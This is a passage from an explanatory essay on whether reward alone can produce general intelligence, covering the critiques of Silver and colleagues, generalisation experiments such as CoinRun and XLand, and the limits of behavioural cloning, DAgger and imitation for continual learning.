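In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat complains that Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at a goal by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares this to saying that accumulating a lot of money is enough to become wealthy, which is true but doesn't explain how anyone gets the money.

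The complaint is largely fair against the claim about maximisers. If an agent earned a great deal of reward without some ability, a defender could always answer that its environment had not required that ability. A learner can fail, but the claim about learners is nearly as hard to refute as stated. Silver and colleagues specify no algorithm, environment or amount of experience, so a defender can blame any failure on one of these. Slides for a McGill University course on the paper call it a thought experiment and suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. As a thought experiment, the claim is useful because it gives researchers an objective to try, but it becomes a prediction only when someone specifies the algorithm, the environment and the amount of experience.

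### Where new behaviour comes from

Roitblat's other main objection is that reward only selects among actions that already occur, making some more likely and others less likely. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. In evolution, mutation and recombination supply the variety that selection acts on, and Roitblat argues that programmers supply it in artificial agents.

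An agent that chooses at random among ten actions will complete a particular sequence of 20 actions about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, no realistic amount of experience will be enough for the agent to learn it.

Silver and colleagues partly answer this when they respond to the worry that a reward signal carries too little information. The agent can learn a value function, which gives it a signal at every step, or a model of its environment, which lets it try out plans without acting. It can then build long behaviours from short ones. An agent that has learned to carry pebbles in its hands may discover by chance that it can carry them in a bag, and later that it can push them in a cart, because each improvement earns more pebbles than the last. This works wherever there is a chain of small improvements, which the quarry lacks, at least in the version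 above with 100 days of no reward. An agent would have to plan for the quarry or learn about quarries from someone else.

Roitblat also points to the help that designers give. AlphaZero, the DeepMind board-game program that Silver and colleagues cite as evidence, had the rules of the game, a fixed representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching them. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Roitblat concludes that much of AlphaZero's intelligence came from its designers, and that a general agent would have to formulate problems for itself.

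*Reward is enough* allows for agents that start with innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, and Silver and colleagues expect designers to build some knowledge into artificial agents too. They claim that one objective is enough, which is compatible with a good deal of built-in structure. This answers the charge that they believe in a blank slate, but it also makes the hypothesis less surprising, because they state no limit on how much designers can contribute.

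### Is intelligence more than one motive?

Glukhov traces the hypothesis to *Homo economicus*, the economist's model of a person who always acts to maximise wealth. That model fails even for economic behaviour. People keep innovating even though the rest of society captures most of the benefit, which probably leaves the typical innovator with a negligible or slightly negative expected reward. People also turn to crime when lawful work would earn them more over a lifetime. Glukhov argues that people rely on habits, norms and commitments because they usually cannot calculate the rewards of their choices in advance.

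A defender could reply that money is the wrong reward and that the innovator enjoys inventing things. This is consistent with the work of Singh and colleagues, in which the best reward for an agent to learn from can differ from the measure of its success. But a defender who may choose a new reward for each person can account for any behaviour, which brings back Roitblat's complaint about circularity. A better reply, where machines are concerned, is that Glukhov's evidence counts against reward as an explanation of how people behave. An engineer needs to know only whether reward could produce a capable agent, and an agent might become intelligent in a way that people did not.

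Another of Glukhov's arguments applies to machines directly. It concerns the difference between improving something and inventing something, and the example is sending a message over a noisy channel. The simplest protection is to send the same signal N times. The chance of an error is then roughly proportional to fᴺ, where f is a number below 1, while the cost rises with every repetition. The sender wants to maximise

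R(N) = −αfᴺ − βN

where α is the cost of an error and β the cost of one transmission. With f = 0.1, α = 1,000 and β = 1, sending twice scores −12, three times −4 and four times −4.1, so the best choice is three. Block codes do far better. They attach to each block of data a short summary from which the receiver can detect and repair errors. But no value of N is a block code. Glukhov concludes that optimisation can improve a repetition code, while block codes are inventions, which an agent trained on a single reward could never recreate.

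The example shows only that a search over N cannot find a block code, because block codes are not among the candidates. A search over computer programs would include them, and a reward for efficient and accurate transmission would rank them above any repetition code. Whether a learner would ever find one is Roitblat's selection problem again, and depends on how hard the search is. Glukhov does not prove that a learner could never find one.

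### How much the environment contributes

Intelligent behaviour may come more from the environment than from the reward. Glukhov cites economic simulations in which traders with no intelligence bid in a market with realistic rules. The market as a whole behaves believably, which Glukhov attributes to the rules.

Silver and colleagues argue that intelligence in some form does not depend on the specifics of an agent's environment. Friends, teachers, tools and libraries will shape which abilities the agent develops, but they note that human brains acquire sophisticated abilities in any culture. This answer is reasonable for people, who all live among other people, but less helpful to an engineer who has to build or choose an environment. According to the McGill slides, most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough".

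In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander argues that it is especially hard to specify a suitable environment for learning to design reinforcement learning agents. People can design such agents, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to as well. An environment that rewarded an agent for every new agent it designed would encourage it to produce many simple ones. The environment would have to reward good designs, which would require a measure of how good an agent is in general. Alexander adds that showing abilities one at a time can never cover them all. If agents can learn chess, they should also be able to design agents that learn chess, then design agents that design such agents, and so on.

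Alexander also doubts that the human world is literally a reinforcement learning environment. Newtonian physics described the universe very successfully, but the universe turned out not to be Newtonian. Reward may likewise be a good approximation for many human abilities and still miss some. This doubt matters less for an artificial agent, because engineers can connect it to the world through sensors and motors and build in a reward. But they cannot infer that it will develop every human ability merely because humans did in the same world.

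### What reward-trained agents have learned in general

Experiments can test a more modest version of the hypothesis, that agents become more general as their environment becomes more varied. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple video game called CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and touching an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels, so experimenters can have as many as they want.

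Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. They then tested each one on levels it had never seen, with no further learning. If an agent does much better on its training levels than on new ones, it has overfitted, meaning that it has learned those levels more than the game. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still noticeably with 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels performed best.

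With only 500 training levels, agents did better on new levels if they had a deeper neural network or were trained with techniques that discourage memorising. Replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones during training helped more than any one of those techniques alone. With the reward unchanged, how well agents generalised depended on the levels, the network and the amount of randomness.

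*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, called Procgen. The agents saw only 64×64-pixel colour images and chose from 15 actions. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. In many games, adding training levels beyond a certain point also improved performance on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as an unplanned curriculum.

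A rising score can be misleading, as one of the Procgen experiments shows. Cobbe and colleagues gave the agents the same levels in the same order each time, much as in older benchmarks built on Atari games, instead of drawing levels at random. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, performance collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

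These results support Silver and colleagues on one point, since variety in the environment did push agents towards more general skills. But the skills were general only in a narrow sense. Each agent trained on a single game and was tested on new levels of that same game, which a person can usually play in CoinRun after completing ten others.

DeepMind tried a much wider range of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world presented in 2021. Software generated the terrain, the objects and the goals, such as putting one coloured object near another or staying out of an opponent's sight. The final agents trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, from some 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind then tested them on games it had held back from training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve,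 which is a much lower standard than playing well. When they had not found a solution, they often moved objects around until something worked.

In 2023 DeepMind followed this with the Adaptive Agent. In an expanded XLand, it had to discover hidden rules about what happened when certain objects touched, and it had several attempts at each task. It kept a memory of earlier attempts, but its network did not change. On new tasks it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did. This was a considerable advance on CoinRun, where the agents did not adapt during the test. It was still not continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge and skills after training through lasting changes in the system, because the agent lost what it had found out about a task once its memory was cleared.

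The XLand agents gained their breadth by training on millions of tasks that shared the same physics, kinds of object and way of stating goals. DeepMind's engineers supplied the variety by writing a task generator, and the agents became general within its range. The agent in the pebble example instead pursues one reward in one rich world. The experiments therefore leave open whether an agent could gain the same breadth, or more, from a single life in a world not designed to train it.

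### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton restated the case for agents that learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They concede that earlier reward-trained agents mastered board games, video games and other simulated tasks but "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models, trained on human text, achieved much greater breadth. Silver and Sutton argue that this training also limits them, because a system that learns only from people cannot discover what people do not know.

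*Reward is enough* already contained the core of this argument. A large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, but an agent that can act can discover errors in its knowledge and try behaviours absent from the data. In the 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from earlier centuries. Depending on the period, it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, God or Newton's laws. No amount of further thought in the same terms would have corrected it, whereas people revised their explanations by testing them against the world.

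Silver and Sutton argue that when an expert judges an agent's proposals before anyone has tried them, the agent cannot learn strategies that the expert underrates. They want grounded rewards, which measure the results of the agent's actions. For a cake recipe, that would mean asking people who ate the cake whether they enjoyed it, instead of asking a baker whether the recipe looks right. The reward can still come from human opinion, as long as people are judging the result.

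The new paper also relies less on a single fixed reward. Silver and Sutton still think such a reward might be enough for broad intelligence, but they accept that users will want to direct an agent to different goals, so they sketch a reward that adapts to each user. Their agents would also learn over months or years, carry knowledge from one task to the next, and use a learned model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions.

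"Welcome to the Era of Experience" cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as evidence that the shift to learning from experience has begun. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with software checking every step. This supports the claim that experience can take a system beyond its human data. But it is poor evidence that reward alone is enough, because AlphaProof started with human data and worked in an environment that is unusually fast and gives exact answers.

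Few real environments let an agent gather experience as quickly as a simulated game like CoinRun. An agent that acted in the physical world ten times a second would need almost ten months of continuous action to get as much experience as one CoinRun agent. Silver and Sutton recognise this constraint and give the example of a new drug, which still needs trials that can't be completed overnight. They mention that the constraint may make AI safer by slowing its self-improvement, but it is equally a difficulty for their own proposal. Agents with good world models might need far less real experience, but the paper proposes a research direction and reports no experiment that measures how much less.

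Both of its authors have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, based in London and registered in November 2025 (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). Its stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* described negotiations in 2026 over a first investment of about $1 billion. In June the company named Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had added six people with the title of cofounder and had a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). These announcements show that investors and experienced researchers take the idea seriously,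 but they provide no evidence about what an agent trained in this way can do.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they said they want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and called training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They based this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. This resembles the earlier argument about the Arctic and Africa, and implies that even a very large XLand would not be enough. Sutton also said that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable". An agent that kept its old skills while learning new ones for years outside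 a simulator would support the hypothesis much more strongly than either founder's confidence does.

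## How agents learn by copying demonstrations, and where copying fails

An agent that copies a demonstrator does not have to find its first success by chance, which is often the slowest part of learning from reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, add that many tasks, such as grasping an object with a robot hand, are simple to demonstrate but hard to write a reward for. Dean Pomerleau used copying to train a neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images as early as 1988, and others have since used it for helicopter flight, navigation and games.

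### Behavioural cloning, step by step

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a set of questions with known answers. Each question is a recorded situation s, and the answer is the action a that the demonstrator took in it. Training looks for the policy π that makes the sum of

log π(a | s)

over all the recorded steps as large as possible. Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the policy, placed in each recorded situation in turn, would choose every one of the demonstrator's actions. (Pretraining a language model maximises the same quantity, with the next word as the action.)

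Suppose the kitchen robot is learning from a recording in which a person, halfway along the worktop, wipes to the right. The robot's policy gives wiping left a probability of 0.5, wiping right 0.3 and lifting the cloth 0.2, so the log-probability of the person's action is log 0.3 = −1.20. The network computes these probabilities from three scores, one for each action. To raise the log-probability fastest, training increases the demonstrated action's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, or 0.7, and lowers the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, 0.5 and 0.2. If the scores change by these amounts, the probabilities become about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15, and the log-probability rises to −0.57. Real training changes the network's weights in much smaller steps, averaged over many recorded situations. Because the same weights also produce the scores for similar situations,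 the robot can learn to wipe worktops that nobody recorded.

Behavioral cloning makes the demonstrator's action more probable, much as an actor-critic does with an action that turned out better than predicted. Because the correction comes from the demonstrator's choice, every recorded step provides a useful one, and the robot doesn't have to move during training. But the objective contains no information about consequences. Wiping left where the person wiped right may not matter, while letting go of a plate half a second early breaks it, and the objective counts both as the same kind of mismatch.

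### How small errors add up

All the situations in the training data come from the demonstrator's behaviour. Once the robot acts for itself, its actions determine what it sees next. A small mistake can put it in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and so it drifts further from the situations it was trained on.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs at most 1, and the copy disagrees with the demonstrator with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets. The copy's expected total cost can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as

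T²ε

and there are tasks on which the loss really does grow with the square of T.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1% per step, the formula gives 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows for the copy losing every step. A more typical bad case is an agent that never recovers from an error, such as a robot that knocks over a bucket of water and can do nothing useful afterwards. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to an average of about 37 lost steps over the whole task. An agent that recovers at once loses only the steps on which it errs, about one in 100.

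Over 10 steps, the agent that cannot recover loses about half a step on average. Making the task ten times longer makes that loss about seventy times larger, but for the agent that recovers at once, the loss becomes only ten times larger.

### Asking the demonstrator about the agent's own mistakes

More recordings of flawless work do little to teach an agent to recover from mistakes, because the demonstrator rarely needs to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method that collects the missing examples of recovery.

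DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) first trains a policy by ordinary cloning of the demonstrator's own runs. The agent then performs the task with that policy, mistakes included, while the system records every situation the agent gets into. The demonstrator labels each situation with the action he or she would have taken. The system adds these labelled situations to the existing data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. After a number of rounds, it keeps the policy that does best in a separate test. In the early rounds, the demonstrator may also control the agent part of the time, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with situations that a better one would never reach.

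The guarantee for DAgger replaces the square of T with

uTε

plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. Here u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong wipe costs one extra step, u is 1, and the main term for the 100-step task is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If one slip ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the square returns. No amount of advice on recovery helps an agent after an error that nobody could recover from. The ε in this formula also has a different meaning, because it measures the error rate of the best available policy over all the situations the agent got into, and these may be harder to handle than the demonstrator's.

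Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering, and the agent chose how to steer five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. With plain cloning, more laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar. With DAgger, the kart hardly ever fell after five rounds of about a lap each, and it never fell after 15 rounds.

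In a second experiment, the agent learned the platform game Super Mario Bros. from a planning program. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a distance, so its runs contained no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. DAgger agents also got stuck at first, but they received the planner's labels for those moments and learned to jump clear. They eventually covered about 3,000 units of stages around 4,200 units long.

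Cloning errors do much less damage when the agent's actions hardly affect what it sees next. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. The program identified 83.6% of the letters correctly when trained by cloning and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the next input, which still included the image of the next letter, so the program could recover.

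DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and can say what to do in the situations the agent's actions lead to. A planning program can do this easily, but a person has to judge the right steering from an image, thousands of times over, without feeling how the vehicle responds. Pomerleau's method for driving avoids this extra work. It shifts the recorded images sideways, so that they look as they would from a vehicle that had drifted, and pairs them with the steering that would bring it back. But an engineer has to know in advance which errors the agent will make and how to correct them.

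### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, researchers expected cloning to do poorly on long tasks because Ross and Bagnell's bound grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues showed that the square partly reflects how errors are counted. They measured error over whole runs, as the probability that the copy departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. If the copy never departs, it earns the same reward as the demonstrator, and if it does, it loses at most R, the largest total reward possible in a run. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability of a departure, however long the run is.

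They then proved that this chance falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, n. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, cloning with the log-probability objective loses at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the loss down to a tenth of R. The number of steps does not appear. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a task of 10,000 steps needs no more demonstrations than a task of 100. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R grows with the length of the task and so does the loss, but only in proportion.

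This is consistent with the example of the robot and the bucket, which held the error rate at 1% per step, giving a 100-step run a 63% chance of at least one error. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations constant. Longer demonstrations contain more recorded actions, so the same number of them gives the learner more data. If that number is enough to reduce the chance of any departure during a run to 10%, the error rate is about 0.1% per step for a 100-step task and 0.01% for a 1,000-step task.

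The result holds only if one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly and the agent uses one policy throughout, or at least shares most of it between steps, as neural networks do. If the agent learns a separate rule for every step, the number of candidates multiplies with each step, and with a reward at every step the loss again grows with the square of the length of the task. Demonstrators who vary their behaviour at random are also harder to copy. Halving the loss may take four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a consistent demonstrator, and with a reward at every step the number required can also grow with the square of the length.

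Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and on an Atari game. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, cloned it, and varied the length of the runs. They gave the copy the same network architecture as the expert, so some setting of its weights would match the expert. The normalised loss stayed about the same as the runs became longer, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. On a bracket-matching task, where the copy had to close every open bracket in the right order, the loss rose with length. Longer strings needed a more complicated expert, so the copy had more to learn.

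They also proved that even a method that can query the demonstrator, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this result in general without further assumptions. DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one example they constructed, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the rule, whereas DAgger only has to learn the correction.

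The karts and the walking figure probably differ in whether any candidate can match the demonstrator. Ross and colleagues computed the steering as a weighted sum of pixel values from a tiny image, and probably no choice of weights reproduces the way a person steers. Foster and colleagues confirm that when even the best candidate errs at some fixed rate per step, the loss can grow with the square of the task's length, and more demonstrations do not remove this loss. Large modern networks can match the demonstrator much more closely, which may be why cloning on long tasks often works better than the old bound suggests. But a larger network does not help when the agent's observations lack information that the demonstrator used.

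### Missing and misleading information

The planner in the Mario experiment had access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each action would lead to. The agent received only features of the area around Mario and of his recent moves. If the planner delayed a jump because of something that would happen two seconds later, nothing in the agent's input explained the delay. Ross and colleagues did not measure how much this missing information reduced their agents' performance.

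For example, suppose a kitchen robot learns to fetch clean cloths by copying a person who put them away herself, sometimes in the left cupboard and sometimes in the right. She knows where they are, so she always goes straight to the correct cupboard. The robot cannot see through the doors. Half the demonstrations go left and half go right, so it learns to pick a cupboard at random. If it opens the wrong one, it has not learned what to do next, because no recording shows anyone facing an empty cupboard.

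DAgger partly fixes this. When the robot stands in front of the empty cupboard, the person labels the situation "try the other cupboard", and the robot learns to do so. But suppose a note on the fridge gives the location of the cloths. The robot should read it before opening anything, but the person will never label a situation "read the note" because they already know where the cloths are. A well-informed demonstrator doesn't show how to find things out, which an agent in new surroundings needs to do more than almost anything else. A reward for getting the cloth quickly would favour reading the note, although the agent would have to discover by trial and error that the note was worth reading.

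Too much information can also mislead an agent that learns by copying. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a problem they called causal confusion, in which the agent bases its actions on something that accompanied the demonstrator's choices without causing them. In one of their examples, a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained to drive on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were hidden, the same network would have to learn to brake in response to pedestrians.

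Past actions cause the same problem, because people tend to continue what they are doing. Suppose the person in the kitchen recordings switches between wiping and resting once every 20 steps. A policy that repeats its last action then matches the recordings 95% of the time. It would score just as well on new recordings of the same person, so the usual check for overfitting does not reveal the fault. A robot running this policy would keep wiping or resting indefinitely, depending on which it did first.

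The recordings alone may not contain enough information to distinguish what causes the demonstrator's actions from what merely accompanies them. De Haan and colleagues trained policies that relied on different subsets of the observed variables, then used a few questions to the demonstrator, or trial runs scored by a reward, to decide which policy was right. DAgger works for a similar reason. When the robot rests in front of a dirty worktop, the demonstrator labels that situation "wipe", which breaks the link between the last action and the next one. Both remedies go beyond passive copying because the agent has to act and receive feedback on what it did.

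### Can a copy be better than its models?

Intuitively, an agent trained only to copy its demonstrators cannot outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Transcendence*. Suppose several experts contribute equally to the data, and the agent learns to pick each action in each situation exactly as often as they do on average. Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed that of the best expert.

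The proof assumes that the copy picks actions with the probabilities it has learned. A user can instead make it favour the most likely action by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some chess position 60% of the players find the best move, and the rest divide evenly between two blunders. At a temperature of 1 the copy finds the best move 60% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 82% of the time, and near 0 almost always, because the best move is the one most players chose.

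Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on chess games from the website Lichess, whose database for January to October 2023 contains about a billion games. Each network learned only from players rated below a certain level. It read each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character. It never saw the board, a list of the rules or the players' ratings. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the sampling temperature was close to 0. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed the players they had learned from.

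Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Compared with temperature 1, the lowest temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched the first choice of a strong chess program rose from about 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. If they blunder in different places, the vote removes the blunders.

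An agent that copies several experts with different specialities can also outperform each of them. Suppose two cooks provide equal numbers of demonstrations in a kitchen where there are ten possible actions. One knows the oven and acts at random at the fridge, and the other knows the fridge and acts at random at the oven. At the oven, the first cook always chooses the correct action and the second chooses it a tenth of the time, so it makes up 55% of the data, while each wrong action makes up 5%. The same proportions hold at the fridge, so an agent that takes the most common action at each appliance will be right at both.

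The vote fails when most of the demonstrators make the same errors. If 60% of the players fall into the same trap, lowering the temperature makes the copy fall into it every time. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. They found that this group's moves in common positions varied less than those of the weaker groups. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but that the same is not true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. Voting cannot supply what the better players know, because that knowledge is largely missing from the weaker players' games.

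So the demonstrators limit how well a copy can perform, but the copy can still outperform the best of them if their errors are varied and the right action is still the most common one. The two copies that beat their demonstrators did so by 200 to 500 rating points, which is a real improvement but left them far below reward-trained programs such as AlphaZero in the same game. Zhang and colleagues state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise, and their theory assumes that the test resembles the training data. General intelligence, as defined at the start, requires success in new situations, where there may be no demonstrations to learn from.

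### Can a copier learn how to learn?

One way past this limit would be to copy people's ability to learn. People improve on their teachers, so an agent that could copy how they do this might improve on the people it copies. That would be a form of continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current AI systems lack this ability. By default, for example, a language model remembers nothing from one conversation in the next.

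Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that an agent cannot practically acquire the ability to keep learning by imitation. His main example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random play and improving over a million steps. Engineers would train a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, to predict the program's every move during this process, then fix the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to reproduce play of the quality it has seen. He does not expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that the program had not yet found, as the program itself would.

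Byrnes's reason is that the teacher improves by changing its weights, with each change building on earlier ones, while the transformer's weights no longer change. The transformer has to fit everything it works out about the game into its activations, the temporary values it computes from its context (the recent play or text it receives as input). An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would eventually identify the teacher's learning algorithm. But a real transformer can only learn functions that a transformer can compute, and Byrnes thinks it very unlikely that any of these reproduces millions of steps of a different learning algorithm. The only practical way to find out what such an algorithm will eventually learn is to run it, but that means training a learner directly, which makes the imitation unnecessary.

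He applies the same argument to people. A model might imitate a particular person well as she is today, or as she would be after a month of studying mathematics that was in the training data, but it could not imitate how she would think after spending years creating a field that does not yet exist.

### Evidence from learning in context

Some experimental work appears to do what Byrnes considers impractical. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced algorithm distillation. They recorded the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning agents on many related tasks, from first attempts to skilled performance, and trained a transformer to predict each next action from a long stretch of the preceding history. The transformer then improved from one attempt to the next on new tasks while its weights stayed fixed, and it could need fewer attempts than the agents it had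 learned from.

Byrnes objects that the tasks were simple and similar. In one of them, the agent had to find an invisible goal on a small grid. A transformer could do well there by learning to search the grid until it received a reward and then return to the same place. That strategy is specific to the family of tasks, and identifying which of many similar tasks one faces is much easier than learning an unfamiliar one. Fast improvement also doesn't prove that an agent has become a better learner. Someone who has watched a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game may need only two, because the friend's attempts revealed the opponent's weakness.

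In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) prove that a simplified transformer block with fixed weights can carry out the updates of known reinforcement learning methods, including an actor-critic method. They also show that training the block to mimic a teacher leads to the required weights, if it starts close enough to them and the training problems are varied enough. In their experiments, transformers trained on small, randomly generated problems recovered the predicted structure and did well on new problems.

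This rules out the strong claim that no copier with fixed weights can learn a learning rule. It is much weaker evidence against the practical claim, because the test problems were small enough to describe in a table and the activations had to track only a few values. By contrast, the learner in Byrnes's example has a whole neural network to update, and it improves by building new features of the game on top of older ones.

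### Notes to oneself

A language model can also use its own writing, which becomes part of its context. It could record that a certain kind of bug usually comes from a certain file, and look there first the next time. Several critics of Byrnes's argument made this point. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent already improved in a similar way from its memory of earlier attempts, though it had learned to do so through reward rather than copying.

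Byrnes replies with an argument about serial depth, the number of computations a system can perform one after another. A transformer produces each word in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below it. Suppose engineers trained a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put a textbook on the subject into its context. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Every pass starts at the bottom layer with the same weights, which were trained without any of these concepts. If the chain of concepts needs more steps than the layers can perform, the model never reaches the end of it. He thinks the model's own notes don't help, because they only add more text to the context, as further pages of the textbook would. A student would need weeks with the same book,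 but the early chapters would change her brain before she read the later ones.

The critics answer that writing removes the limit on depth. The model can write down what its top layers work out on one pass, and its bottom layers can read it on the next. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words performs about a million layers of computation in sequence. If it writes a clear enough explanation of matrices, its lower layers might turn that explanation into a usable concept, leaving the upper layers free to work on eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for writing such clear explanations. Another reply is that automating much of today's research might not require learning a subject as new and as deep as linear algebra once was.

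The number of steps is therefore less of an obstacle than Byrnes suggests, but the upper layers can influence the lower ones on the next pass only through the words they choose. A choice among 100,000 possible words carries about 17 bits, whereas the internal state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers. Whether explanations in words can make up for the lost information is an empirical question that neither side has settled. Engineers could also periodically train the model on its own notes. Byrnes accepts that such a system would count as a continual learner if it worked. The lasting improvement would then come from the procedure that updates the weights, not from imitation.

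### What experiment would decide it

Byrnes describes a suitable test of algorithm distillation. Researchers would record many agents as they learn, but cut off every record well before the agents reach their best performance. A transformer trained on these shortened records would play with fixed weights for as long as the original agents took to finish learning. It should level off near the best play in its records if it had learned only what skilled and unskilled play look like, but if it had learned how to improve, it should pass that level and follow the agents' later progress, which was cut from the records.

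The tasks would have to be too hard for a simple search strategy, and some should differ in kind from the training tasks. The researchers should also compare the transformer with one trained on the same records in shuffled order, which contain the same play but show no progress. Repeating the test with teachers that need a thousand, a hundred thousand and ten million steps would show at what point, if any, the copy falls behind. A single success on a short task would be weak evidence, because Byrnes already accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of weight changes.

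The linear algebra example could also become an experiment, though a more expensive one. Researchers would train a large model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, which would exclude much of modern physics, statistics and computer science. They would then give the model linear algebra textbooks and unlimited room for notes, and set it problems whose solutions are not in the books. A second copy would receive the same books and also update its weights on them. If the first copy did as well as the second, notes would be an adequate substitute for changing the weights, at least for a subject of that depth. Byrnes predicts that the first copy would fail completely, and said in 2026 that nobody had tried the experiment.

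## Imitation driven by reward

Byrnes's argument applies to systems trained to reproduce behaviour. People copy one another too, but Byrnes thinks they do it in a very different way. Pretraining turns whatever a language model reads into a tendency to write similar text. A person who overhears an angry customer may be able to predict the next insult without becoming any more likely to shout it. For people, copying is an action like any other, and they do it when they expect something from it, such as a cleaner pan or the approval of someone they admire. (Byrnes also considers social drives of this kind as a possible model for safe rewards.)

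A kitchen robot trained by behavioral cloning on recordings of a good cook and a careless one learns to act like both, in proportion to how often each appears. A robot that copies others to earn reward could dry glasses the way the good cook does, ignore the careless cook, and stop copying either once it found a better way. Engineers can reward the agent directly for resembling a demonstrator, or copying may help the agent with a task that already earns reward.

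### Working out what the demonstrator wanted

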